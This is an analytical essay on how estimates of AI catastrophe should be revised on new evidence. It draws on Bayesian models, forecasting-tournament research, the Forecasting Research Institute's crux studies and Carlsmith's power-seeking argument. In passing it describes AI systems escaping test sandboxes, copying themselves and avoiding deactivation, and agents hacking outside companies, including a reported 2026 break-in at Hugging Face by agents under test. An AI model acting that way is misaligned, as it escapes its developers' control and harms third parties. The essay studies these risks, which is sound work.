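Harriet can use her models to calculate how far new evidence should move her 5.7% estimate, while someone who simply guessed 5.7% has to adjust it by intuition. The simplest example of this difference involves an unknown chance and no models of AI.

### Two people at 10%

Suppose an AI company tests whether each new system can get out of a sealed environment. Two engineers, Ana and Ben, both think there is a 10% chance that the next system will get out. Ana is new to this kind of test, so she spreads her weights over the possible values of the chance along a Beta(1,9) curve, from the same family as the curve for the coin. Ben has years of experience with similar systems, so he uses a Beta(10,90) curve, which is concentrated much more tightly around 10%.

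With a curve Beta(a, b), a person's credence in an escape is a/(a + b). After n further tests with k escapes, it becomes:

(a + k)/(a + b + n)

The numbers a and b therefore work like counts of past escapes and failures to escape. Ana reasons as though she had seen one escape in ten tests, and Ben as though he had seen ten in a hundred.

| What they see | Ana, Beta(1,9) | Ben, Beta(10,90) |
|---|---|---|
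| Nothing yet | 10% | 10% |
| One test, one escape | 18.2% | 10.9% |
| One test, no escape | 9.1% | 9.9% |
| Ten tests, no escapes | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| Ten tests, ten escapes | 55.0% | 18.2% |

Ana and Ben start from the same figure, see the same test and apply the same rule, but one escape nearly doubles Ana's credence, to 18.2%, and hardly changes Ben's. Ben would have to see ten escapes in ten tests to reach 18.2%.

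A colleague who wrote down only "10%" would have to guess a likelihood ratio for the escape. The right ratio is 2 for Ana and 1.1 for Ben, and the 10% figure doesn't help the colleague choose between them. After an escape, any figure from 10% to 100% is correct for some distribution with a mean of 10%. Someone certain that the chance is 10% should stay at 10%, while someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that all such systems can get out and a 90% chance that none can should go to 100%.

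Ana and Ben can repeat their test, which nobody can do with extinction. An escape from a test environment is at most a precursor, an earlier observable event that would be evidence of how likely the catastrophe is. To estimate the probability of the catastrophe from the precursor, they would need something like Harriet's models.

### A year of fast progress

Harriet's 5.7% came from weights of 5% on the runaway model, 70% on the warning-shot model and 25% on the hype model. Suppose AI systems improve over the next year faster than most forecasters expected. Harriet thinks such a year has a probability of 0.8 if the runaway model is right, 0.4 if the warning-shot model is right and 0.1 if the hype model is right. These likelihoods are invented, and finding defensible ones is harder than the arithmetic that follows.

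She also assumes that the news affects her probability of catastrophe only by changing how likely she thinks each model is. After a fast year, for example, the probability of catastrophe within the warning-shot model is still 1%.

To revise her weights, she multiplies each one by the likelihood next to it, which gives 0.04, 0.28 and 0.025. These products add up to 0.345, the probability she gave to a fast year before it happened. She then divides each product by 0.345 to get the new weights. If the following year is fast too, she repeats the calculation with the new weights.

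| | Before | Likelihood of a fast year | After one fast year | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway model | 5% | 0.8 | 11.6% | 21.8% |
| Warning-shot model | 70% | 0.4 | 81.2% | 76.5% |
| Hype model | 25% | 0.1 | 7.2% | 1.7% |
| Probability of catastrophe | 5.7% | | 12.4% | 22.6% |

Harriet's p(doom) more than doubles after the first fast year, even though she also becomes more confident in the fairly safe warning-shot model. Her probabilities for that model and the more dangerous model both rise, while her probability for the hype model falls.

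The first fast year multiplies her odds of catastrophe by about 2.3 and the second by about 2.1. The second multiplier is smaller because the first fast year changes the mix of futures without a catastrophe. At the start, many of them are futures in which AI is mostly hype and a fast year would be surprising. After one fast year, nearly all of them belong to the warning-shot model, where fast years are fairly common, so another one is weaker evidence of catastrophe.

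If Harriet had forgotten her models and remembered only that a fast year multiplies the odds by 2.3, she would reach about 25% after two fast years and 44% after three, instead of the correct 22.6% and 36.9%. The error after two years is small compared with the doubt about the likelihoods. If a fast year had a probability of 0.6 in the runaway model instead of 0.8, the first one would raise her probability only to 9.8%. She also counts the second year as independent evidence about the models. If one breakthrough made both years fast, the second should count for less.

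A remembered multiplier is less reliable for a different kind of news. Suppose an AI accident kills several people and governments respond with strict limits. Many people would raise their p(doom) by feel. But Harriet thinks such events are most likely under the warning-shot model, so she might give them a probability of 0.5 in that model, 0.05 in the runaway model and 0.1 in the hype model. Her probability of catastrophe then falls from 5.7% to 1.6%.

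Two people with the same p(doom) may have to update in opposite directions on the same evidence. Harriet's friend Omar also says 5.7%, but he worries that people will hand control to AI so gradually that nobody becomes alarmed. He gives this gradual model a weight of 10% and, if it is right, puts the chance of catastrophe at 57%. He gives the other 90% to a safe model, in which there is no danger. He thinks a fast year has a probability of 0.2 under the gradual model and 0.4 under the safe one. After a fast year, Omar should go down to 3.0%, while Harriet should go up to 12.4%. Their original 5.7% is not enough to work out either update.

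### Years in which nothing happens

People sometimes argue that we should lower the probability of an AI catastrophe because none has occurred so far. Whether that follows depends on what they were unsure about.

Two residents of a town below a volcano both put the chance of a destructive eruption next year at 1%. The first is certain that the chance is 1% every year, so she should still say 1% after 50 quiet years. The second is unsure of the yearly chance and spreads his weights along Beta(1,99). After 50 quiet years, his credence for the next year falls to 1/150, or 0.67%, because a long quiet spell is much more probable if the yearly chance is low. The probability of 50 quiet years is about 95% if the yearly chance is 0.1%, and about 8% if it is 5%.

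This reasoning works well for natural threats to humanity, because the record is so long. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the fact that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years to conclude that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. If the chance were 1 in 14,000 every year, humans would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long. At 1 in 87,000, they would have had about a 10% chance. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think these bounds are unlikely to be biased by the fact that only a surviving species can examine its own record. The bounds are also consistent with extinction rates among other mammals.

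Those 200,000 years cannot provide a similar bound for AI, because AI did not exist for almost all of them. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, an online essay, illustrates the general point with the Gherkin, a London building finished in 2003. The Gherkin could not collapse before it was built, so only the years since 2003 count as evidence that it is stable. Similarly, the essay starts counting years without nuclear war only once two countries had nuclear weapons.

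For AI, the estimate depends on when the count begins. Someone who applied Beta(1,99) to AI catastrophe from 1956, the field's usual founding date, would by now give it a chance of about 0.6% a year. But almost all of the fall from 1% would come from years in which no AI system could have caused a catastrophe. Those years would have passed without one whether advanced AI eventually turns out to be safe or deadly, so the likelihood ratio for each is 1.

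Years of AI development also differ from one another, unlike the volcano's. A commenter on the essay objects to using Laplace's rule for AI development because improving technology makes success more likely over time. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* addresses the related problem of estimating when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. By AGI he means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and as cheaply. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI did not yet exist. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that the basic version of his method treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success.

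Davidson's example starts with a 1 in 300 chance of AGI in the first year. With a Beta(1,299) distribution, 64 years without AGI reduce that chance only to 1 in 364, so the absence of AGI by 2020 was weak evidence against its arrival soon afterwards. His estimates depended more on what he counted as a trial. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% if each calendar year was a trial, 8% if he counted percentage increases in the total work done by AI researchers, and 15% if he counted percentage increases in the computing power behind the largest systems. He expected the number of researchers and computing power to grow quickly, so the years up to 2036 would contain many more trials than the same number of earlier years.

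He gave each version of the method a weight instead of picking one of these definitions, and he revised the weights by how well each version had predicted the absence of AGI, just as Harriet revises hers. If two versions start with equal weights, and the absence of AGI so far had a probability of 50% under one and 25% under the other, their weights become two thirds and one third. Davidson's overall figure for 2036 was about 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible. He deliberately left out what AI systems could already do, so the 8% was a starting point for anyone taking that evidence into account.

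The yearly risk from systems that nobody has built can rise while nothing happens. Suppose someone assigns a 20% chance to a catastrophe in the next ten years, spread evenly at 2 percentage points per year. After five years without one, 10 of those points remain, along with the 80 points for no catastrophe in the ten years. The probability of a catastrophe by the original date has fallen to 10/90, or 11.1%, but the probability of one in the next year has risen from 2% to 2/90, or 2.2%.

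Years without a catastrophe become informative once AI systems are powerful enough that a person's models predict different outcomes. If Harriet's runaway model gives a 40% chance of catastrophe within five years of AI taking over most AI research, five quiet years after that point would lower the weight she gives the model from 5% to about 3%. Quiet years before that point would not lower the weight, even if there were fifty of them.

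### In defence of the single number

None of this shows a problem with the figure 5.7%. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal models, argues in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013) that ordinary probabilities already determine how a person should respond to new evidence, as long as the person has enough of them. His paper uses a football example from de Finetti.

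Someone is asked for the probability that a team will win but hesitates to give a figure, because the result depends on whether the star player is suspended, whether the field is dry and whether the players will get a bonus for winning. The person puts the probabilities of these at 60%, 70% and 20%. The team's chance of winning ranges from 40%, if all three factors are unfavourable, to 70%, if all three are favourable, and averaging over the eight combinations gives 53%. Then a member of the disciplinary committee says that the player will not be suspended, and the weather report favours a wet field by four to one. The person can now update the probability to about 56%. Both the range and the response to the news follow from the person's opinions about football, so there was no need to assign a probability to a probability.

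Harriet can do the same with a joint probability function, which gives a probability to every combination of events. For one year of progress and one possible catastrophe, four combinations are enough.

| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast year | 4.28% | 30.22% | 34.5% |
| No fast year | 1.42% | 64.08% | 65.5% |
| Total | 5.7% | 94.3% | 100% |

If the year is fast, she keeps the top row and divides 4.28 by 34.5, which gives 12.4%. If it is not, she divides 1.42 by 65.5 and gets 2.2%. The table no longer lists the three models, but the answers are the same.

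*Higher Order Probabilities* (2013), by the philosopher Henry Kyburg, reaches a similar conclusion by showing that joint distributions can always replace higher-order probabilities. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) accepts that higher-order probabilities exist but derives them entirely from the original model. On this view, Harriet can correctly tell a journalist "5.7%", but it would be a mistake to throw away the table and then try to revise the 5.7% by itself.

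The defence is sound, but it applies only to people who have something like the table. A complete table also quickly becomes impractical. With ten possible pieces of news instead of one, it would need 2,048 combinations. If the pieces of news are independent within each model, Harriet's three models would need only three weights, three probabilities of catastrophe and thirty likelihoods. A complete table would contain all the information in the models, but the models are short enough for a person to write down and argue about.

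### When revision by feel is good enough

Some people revise probabilities very well without writing down any models. The best evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, whose researchers included the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. Its volunteers gave probabilities for events in world politics and could revise them until each question closed. The organisers encouraged them to explain their forecasts but did not ask for hypotheses or likelihoods.

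Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied how 515 of these volunteers revised their forecasts on 481 questions, which stayed open for a median of 81 days. The average forecaster made two forecasts per question, counting the first, and changed the probability by 20 percentage points at each revision. A separate group of superforecasters, who worked in teams, made 5.1 forecasts per question and changed the probability by 11 points at each revision.

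To see whether these habits were related to accuracy, the researchers repeatedly split each person's questions at random into two halves, then measured how the person revised on one half and how accurate they were on the other. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between forecast and outcome. This version runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. People who made small, frequent revisions averaged 0.29, compared with 0.43 for those who made large, infrequent ones.

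The researchers warn against concluding that people should revise their forecasts in small steps. Forecasters who made small revisions were already more accurate with their first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Frequent revisers started out no more accurate than others and gained their advantage later, presumably by taking in more news. When the researchers recalculated everyone's forecasts with smaller revisions, scores worsened by up to 4%. Revisions 20% to 30% larger would have improved scores by 0.3%. But a separate test of volatility suggested that the average forecaster moved their forecasts too much, so it remains unclear from the tournament whether people generally overreact.

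About half the participants, chosen at random, received roughly an hour of training on using base rates, combining sources and revising forecasts. The training improved accuracy by about 8–10% and made revisions 12% smaller on average, although nobody had told the participants to make small revisions. The instruction to start from base rates may partly explain the smaller revisions, since a forecaster who starts with a sound base rate has less reason to make a large change after each headline.

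*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 990 forecasters from the same tournament. Forecasters' accuracy had a correlation of 0.57 with making smaller revisions, 0.52 with forecasting more often, and 0.70 with accuracy in the previous season. The accuracy measure rewarded people for answering more questions, so some of the link with frequent forecasting may reflect diligence. For individual forecasts, the correlations with revision size and frequency fell to 0.13 and 0.09. These habits help to identify good forecasters but are of little use in judging a particular forecast.

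Informal updating had advantages in the tournament that it lacks with AI catastrophe. Forecasters saw their scores and could learn from them how strongly to react to news. Most questions were about gradual developments, and Atanasov and colleagues caution that their results may not apply where large shifts are common, such as in drug trials, which release a few highly informative results. In *[Draft] The humble cosmologist’s P(doom) paradox*, titotal accepts that people who guess and adjust can forecast politics extremely well, but adds that the evidence covers near-term events with probabilities of roughly 5% to 95%.

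That range matters because people tend to revise in percentage points. Going from 30% to 31% multiplies the odds by only 1.05, so a careless extra point does little harm, but going from 0.1% to 1.1% multiplies them by 11. Someone with a very low p(doom) who adds a point after an alarming headline has treated the headline as strong evidence, probably without meaning to.

Harriet could still use informal updating for part of her problem. The question of whether AI progress this year will beat most forecasts is much like those in the tournament, because its probability is in the middle of the range and she will know the answer within months. She can start at 34.5%, follow the news and adjust by feel, then use her score at the end of the year to do better next time. She needs the models only to work out what the answer implies about catastrophe, because she will never be able to score that step.

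## What counts as evidence before any catastrophe has happened?

A fast year changed Harriet's estimate because her three models gave it different probabilities. If they had all given it the same probability, she would have learned nothing about catastrophe from it. Some critics of p(doom) assume that this is the normal case. They think the serious rival accounts of AI fit everything that can happen before a catastrophe about equally well, so we will never learn from the news which one is right.

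### Why evidence might never separate the models

A critic who argues this way can grant that people reason perfectly, with unlimited computing power and no biases. The argument then needs four premises.

The first sets the standard that a probability describes the world, and not just the beliefs of the person giving it, only if all reasonable scientific frameworks produce roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The probability of a large asteroid impact, which scientists can estimate from data, meets this standard.

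Next, the critic claims that people start from frameworks in which different hypotheses are simple. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI, answered with a parable about an approaching asteroid. Disaster is the natural expectation in the asteroid parable and a complication in the surgery comparison. To quantify this, the critic measures a hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it, and halves its prior for each extra bit. Suppose a high-risk model is ten bits shorter than a low-risk one in the first framework and ten bits longer in the second. The prior odds on the high-risk model are then 1,024 to 1 in the first and 1 to 1,024 in the second. If the high-risk model makes catastrophe 90% likely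 and the low-risk model makes it 1% likely, the overall probability of catastrophe is 89.9% in the first framework and 1.1% in the second.

The third premise is that both models fit the history of AI up to any catastrophe equally well. The likelihood ratio therefore stays close to 1, as it did for the years before any AI system could have caused a catastrophe. Moving from one framework's odds to the other's would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a million, so this history leaves both the 89.9% and the 1.1% nearly unchanged.

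Finally, the same news can move two camps in opposite directions, as a fast year did with Harriet and Omar. If an AI system finds thousands of unknown security flaws, one camp may see a weapon and the other a way to repair software. The gap between them then widens and narrows, and they could take longer to agree than any government can wait.

The last two premises are in tension. News can change a camp's view only if it is more probable under some of that camp's hypotheses than under others, so for that camp the likelihood ratio isn't 1. The critic can answer that nobody learns anything from uneventful years, but that people draw different lessons from dramatic news. This answer is consistent, but the critic then has to concede that some news is informative.

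The critic also objects that if a catastrophe means the permanent loss of humanity's potential, no observer could ever confirm one, because recovery might come later. That definition does have this problem, but asking whether humans will be extinct by 2100 avoids it.

### A range that more data won't narrow

The economist Charles Manski developed a way of describing what can be concluded from data without further assumptions. Suppose a town asks 1,000 residents whether they support a new road. Of the 800 who answer, 400 say yes. If nobody knows anything about the other 200, the share of supporters among the 1,000 could be anything from 40% to 60%. Asking ten times as many people won't narrow that range if a fifth of them still don't reply. Manski calls such a quantity partially identified. Getting a single figure requires an added assumption, such as that the people who didn't reply support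 the road at the same rate as those who did.

The critic thinks the evidence only partially identifies the probability of AI catastrophe, leaving a very wide range. Researchers can measure how often today's systems misbehave in tests, but any figure for catastrophe also depends on how systems much more capable than today's will behave and how people will respond. This gives Harriet a better reason than hesitation to report a set of probabilities. Her range would show what the evidence leaves open, and readers could see that she reached 5.7% by adding assumptions.

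Even a large amount of relevant data can leave the probability of an extreme event uncertain. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, describes a list of over 13,000 terrorist attacks from a 50-year period, in which the numbers of deaths follow a regular curve. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a probability of about 3 in a billion that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. However, titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously, because the trend holds over three orders of magnitude and would have to hold over another seven. A slight downward bend in the curve would make the probability at least a thousand times smaller.

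### What the models disagree about now

One reply to the critic is that precedents are only one kind of evidence. If aliens who understood physics saw a body the size of the Moon heading straight for their planet, they could work out what would happen even if nothing had ever hit the planet before. It would be absurd for them to call the probability of extinction unknowable. People who argue about AI catastrophe likewise argue about algorithms, economics and institutions, which anyone can study today.

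The critic answers that the aliens agree on the mechanism and only have to measure it, whereas people dispute the mechanism itself in the case of AI. People can also replace one part of their model of AI and keep the rest. Someone who turns out to be wrong about algorithms can correct that part and still believe that institutions will prevent a catastrophe. Once both sides have made their corrections, their models again fit all of history equally well.

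The argument depends on the premise that the models fit the evidence equally well. Different priors don't matter for long when evidence can distinguish between models, as with a coin that anyone can flip, and opposite reactions to news don't by themselves prevent agreement. But corrected models that fit equally well don't return people to their original credences, as an example with three models shows.

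In the tool model, AI systems almost never act against their developers' wishes. In the containment model, they sometimes do and people stop them. In the takeover model, they sometimes do and eventually nobody can stop them. For simplicity, this example treats catastrophe as certain in the takeover model and impossible in the other two. The probability that AI agents attack an outside company is 30% in the containment and takeover models and 2% in the tool model. Ines and Tom both give the tool model 80%. Ines gives containment and takeover 10% each, while Tom gives containment 19.8% and takeover 0.2%.

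| Probability of catastrophe | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 10% | 0.2% |
| After one attack | 39.5% | 0.8% |
| After two attacks | 49.1% | 1.0% |
| Highest figure that such attacks can produce | 50% | 1% |

The first attack roughly quadruples both people's probability of catastrophe because it counts against the tool model, even though, as the critic expects, it doesn't help distinguish takeover from containment. The critic is also right that attacks can raise these probabilities only so far. However many follow, Ines's probability can't rise above 50% or Tom's above 1%, and those limits depend only on how they first divided their weights between takeover and containment.

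Getting past the ceilings would require observations that the two remaining models predict differently, such as whether companies get better or worse at stopping agents as the agents become more capable. Researchers can collect some of that evidence, but none of it will come from systems more capable than any that exist, so part of the answer will always depend on judgement.

The critic proposes that rival camps look for precursors and agree on them in advance. Both sides would have to expect the precursor before a catastrophe and agree on whether seeing it should raise or lower the probability of one.

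### A search for questions that would settle it

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an attempt to find such precursors. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to follow up on its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned about AI, and most came through recommendations from the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism community. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. This time included regular video calls in which opponents summarised each other's views.

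A group of sceptics and a group concerned about AI risk forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This was defined as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the reaction of politicians and the public to AI risk. Both groups could explain the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap.

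The researchers and participants produced about 250 ideas for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind. Most of the 33 they selected for quick forecasts would have an answer by 2030. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. They spent about an hour, instead of ten minutes, on each of four questions.

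The best crux was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. Another question was whether developers would try to disable or destroy one of their own expensive AI systems by 2030 after it had sought power, for example by hacking.

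| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the three abilities | 1% | 25% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 if they do | 1% | 25% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 if they don't | 0.1% | 22.8% |
| Developers try to disable a power-seeking system | 5% | 30% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 if they do | 0.2% | 30% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 if they don't | 0.12% | 17.8% |

Each figure is a separate median, so a column need not add up as one person's beliefs would. To measure how far a question would close the gap, the researchers compared every sceptic with every concerned participant. For the METR question, the pair in the middle of the ranking had the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake put the probability of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found the abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, so the gap would grow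 to about 30 points. If they didn't, Yael would go down to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Rosenberg and colleagues weighted the two results by how likely the pair thought each was, and expected the question to reduce the gap by about 5%, or roughly one point.

So the best crux they found would bring this pair closer together only if nothing alarming happened. Bad news would move both in the same direction, but Yael much further, as it did with Ines and Tom.

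This partly supports the critic. But the 5% is for one question, and nobody asked the participants how they would react to several answers at once. If ten unrelated questions each removed 5% of the remaining disagreement, together they would remove about 40%. Real questions about AI overlap, so the figure for ten would probably be lower.

The long-term forecasts suggest that much of the dispute is about speed. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, of at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population and severe misery. People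 who disagree about speed make different predictions about the coming decades, even if few of the differences will be visible by 2030.

The same news can also push people's estimates in opposite directions. Participants considered a world in which the global economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten would raise their probability of catastrophe, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was coming. Both groups were split this way, so the split can't explain the gap between them.

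Nobody knows how accurate conditional forecasts of this kind are. Concerned participants were asked how likely a catastrophe would be after two incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. Their median answer was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour. Concerned participants had also often said that particular new policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet some lowered them substantially that spring because of attention from politicians.

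### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The 2023 forecasts show what each camp expected before OpenAI agents under test attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The question about power-seeking systems is the closest match to the attack, because its qualifying behaviour includes hacking and getting round developers' attempts to restrict a system. The concerned group's median forecast was 30% and the sceptics' was 5%.

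The event was therefore up to six times as probable on the concerned group's view, if it counts. The question also requires developers to try to disable or destroy the system, and stopping a group of agents is arguably different from disabling the model that runs them. The METR question is a worse match, since a break-in does not show that a model can copy itself or survive attempts to turn it off. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement had already found those criteria unclear and wondered whether they required an AI that could infiltrate secured private computing clusters. The reader thought this would be much harder than meeting the other criteria and would take a team of human engineers.

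Before the incident, an onlooker who thought the two camps equally likely to be right would have put the probability of catastrophe at about 10%, the average of the groups' final medians of 20% and 0.12%. If the incident does count, a ratio of six to one raises that to about 17%. The ratio is rough because it comes from ten-minute forecasts about the whole period to 2030. The calculation also assumes that each camp is either right about both hacking and extinction or wrong about both.

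James, one of the sceptics, explained in 2023 why disaster would probably not follow even if the answer to the METR question was yes. The abilities might be weak, a yes didn't require anyone to be harmed, and people would probably respond with better safeguards. His view is close to Tom's containment model, and he held it before the event, so he didn't invent it afterwards to save his theory. The incident is more awkward for sceptics who expected AI to remain a tool.

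The concerned participants also disagreed about what a positive answer to the METR question would mean. Xander would have added ten percentage points, mainly because it would mean dangerous AI was closer. Zoe would have been slightly reassured that evaluators were good enough to discover such behaviour. Riley expected both a stronger policy response and less time, and couldn't say which would matter more. Zoe's reason applies only partly to Hugging Face, since a test has partly failed if it reveals dangerous behaviour by letting it reach another company.

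The amount of damage seems to have mattered less to these forecasters than whether an AI had acted on its own initiative. Another question was about a cybersecurity breach that killed or injured at least a hundred people. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's notes on the data, a participant called Eve gave such a breach a 15% chance but would have kept her probability of catastrophe at 3% if it happened. The median concerned participant would have stayed at 21% whether or not the breach happened.

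### Conditional trees

The institute also looked for precursors by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, as McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) report in *Conditional Trees*. Each gave a probability that AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 by 2100, then named earlier events that would change it substantially. They could also name further events that would matter if the first happened. The result is a tree with a probability on every branch, and the probability of the final outcome is the weighted average over the branches.

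The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions and asked eight superforecasters how each would affect their estimates. They compared the questions by value of information, which depends on how likely each answer is and how far it would move the forecaster's estimate. In Rosenberg and colleagues' example, Alice puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. Learning the answer is worth about 2% as much to her as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

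McCaslin and colleagues then compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. The best question overall was whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths and the authorities would respond ineffectively. It scored 6.3%, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

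The popular questions were a fairly weak comparison, because nobody had chosen them for what they might reveal about extinction. The scores also depend on how eight people, most of them sceptical about the risk, think they would react to events that may be decades away. The most informative precursor was already a disaster, so it may settle the argument too late to leave much time to act on the answer.

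Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened the question about the final outcome to the public, along with four of the most informative precursors. Visitors to the forecasting website can estimate how likely the final outcome is if each precursor happens and if it doesn't. The essay *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* argues that comparing people through many questions about one shared outcome has a weakness, because people who disagree often start by dividing up the possibilities differently. It suggests using the structure of someone else's model with one's own probabilities. Harriet and Omar could do this with each other's models to find out whether they disagree about facts or about which facts matter.

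### Arguments and repeated news

People often change their minds about AI because of arguments, which aren't observations with known likelihoods. A well-known example is the argument that almost any goal would give a capable AI a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. An ideal Bayesian would already have worked out everything that follows from their beliefs, so they would learn nothing from a valid argument. Real people do learn from arguments, sometimes because they hear of a possibility they had never given any weight. Bayes' rule can't produce this change, because multiplying a weight of zero by any likelihood leaves it at zero.

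A person can instead treat "I have met a convincing argument for this" as the observation. Suppose they think they would meet one with probability 0.9 if the conclusion were true and 0.6 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and a credence of 10% should rise to about 14%. Few people know their own values for these two probabilities, but the ratio should be closer to 1 on a subject where many clever people have spent years looking for arguments, because convincing ones will turn up for false conclusions too.

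The concerned and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project would respond differently to the same evidence. If experts chosen by the concerned group agreed by 2030 that someone had solved the alignment problem in principle, the median concerned participant would lower their probability of catastrophe to 2%, while the median sceptic would stay at 0.1%.

The same form of argument can support opposite conclusions. Teshi, a concerned participant, noticed that sceptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned listed the things that must go right for it to survive. With four steps at 50% each, the sceptics' list gives a 6% chance of extinction and the other list gives 94%. Both calculations assume that the steps are independent. titotal cites the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican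 nomination at 2% by giving him a 50% chance of surviving each of several stages. Trump won the nomination, and titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was to overlook that a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next.

People make the same mistake with news when they count related reports separately. For two reports, A and B, the correct calculation is:

ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B, given A

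Suppose an incident has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises someone's probability from 10% to 18%. They then read an outside investigation and a newspaper article about the incident that add nothing new, so each has a ratio of 1. If they double their odds each time anyway, they reach 47%.

Other people's opinions are especially easy to count twice. titotal describes how one prominent thinker's guess of 5% can spread until it looks like a consensus, even though only one person made an estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants saw such a change as a sign that new evidence had appeared. But a sceptic who has already raised their estimate because of that evidence should not raise it again by the full amount when superforecasters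 respond to the same evidence.

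## How is such a distribution built and kept up to date, and what goes wrong?

Harriet's numbers so far are only illustrations. To get real ones, someone would first fix the event and the date, such as human extinction by 2100. They would then split the question, either into rival models like Harriet's or into a chain of steps that must all happen. For each part, they would ask experts for a range instead of one figure, and record which parts depend on which others. A computer would combine the ranges into a distribution for the outcome. When new information arrived, they would change only the inputs it affects and run the calculation again.

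### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known attempt to break the question into parts for AI is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote as an analyst at Open Philanthropy. He asks whether AI systems that seek power against people's wishes will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. These systems would beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people.

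Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters to go through the same argument. Carlsmith gives their final figures, from May 2023, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 80% |
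| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six figures | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability given | About 5% | 1% |

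The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps and much more optimistic about the last three. Readers could not have seen this from the two totals, 5% and 1%, alone. Some of the disagreement in the table also isn't about forecasting. The last step is about whether losing power to AI would ruin humanity's long-term future, which Carlsmith considers a largely philosophical question.

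Carlsmith called his estimate "highly-unstable". When he used low and high figures for every step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were on his mind.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall probability was now above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the steps. A reader therefore can't tell how much later news should change his total. Doubling the probability of either the third or the fifth step to 80% would bring the total to 10.3%. Suppose researchers then found evidence that affected only the fifth step and was four times as probable if people can contain power-seeking systems as if they can't. His total should then fall to 3.7% if he had doubled the third step, but only to 6.4% if he had doubled the fifth.

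### Monte Carlo simulation

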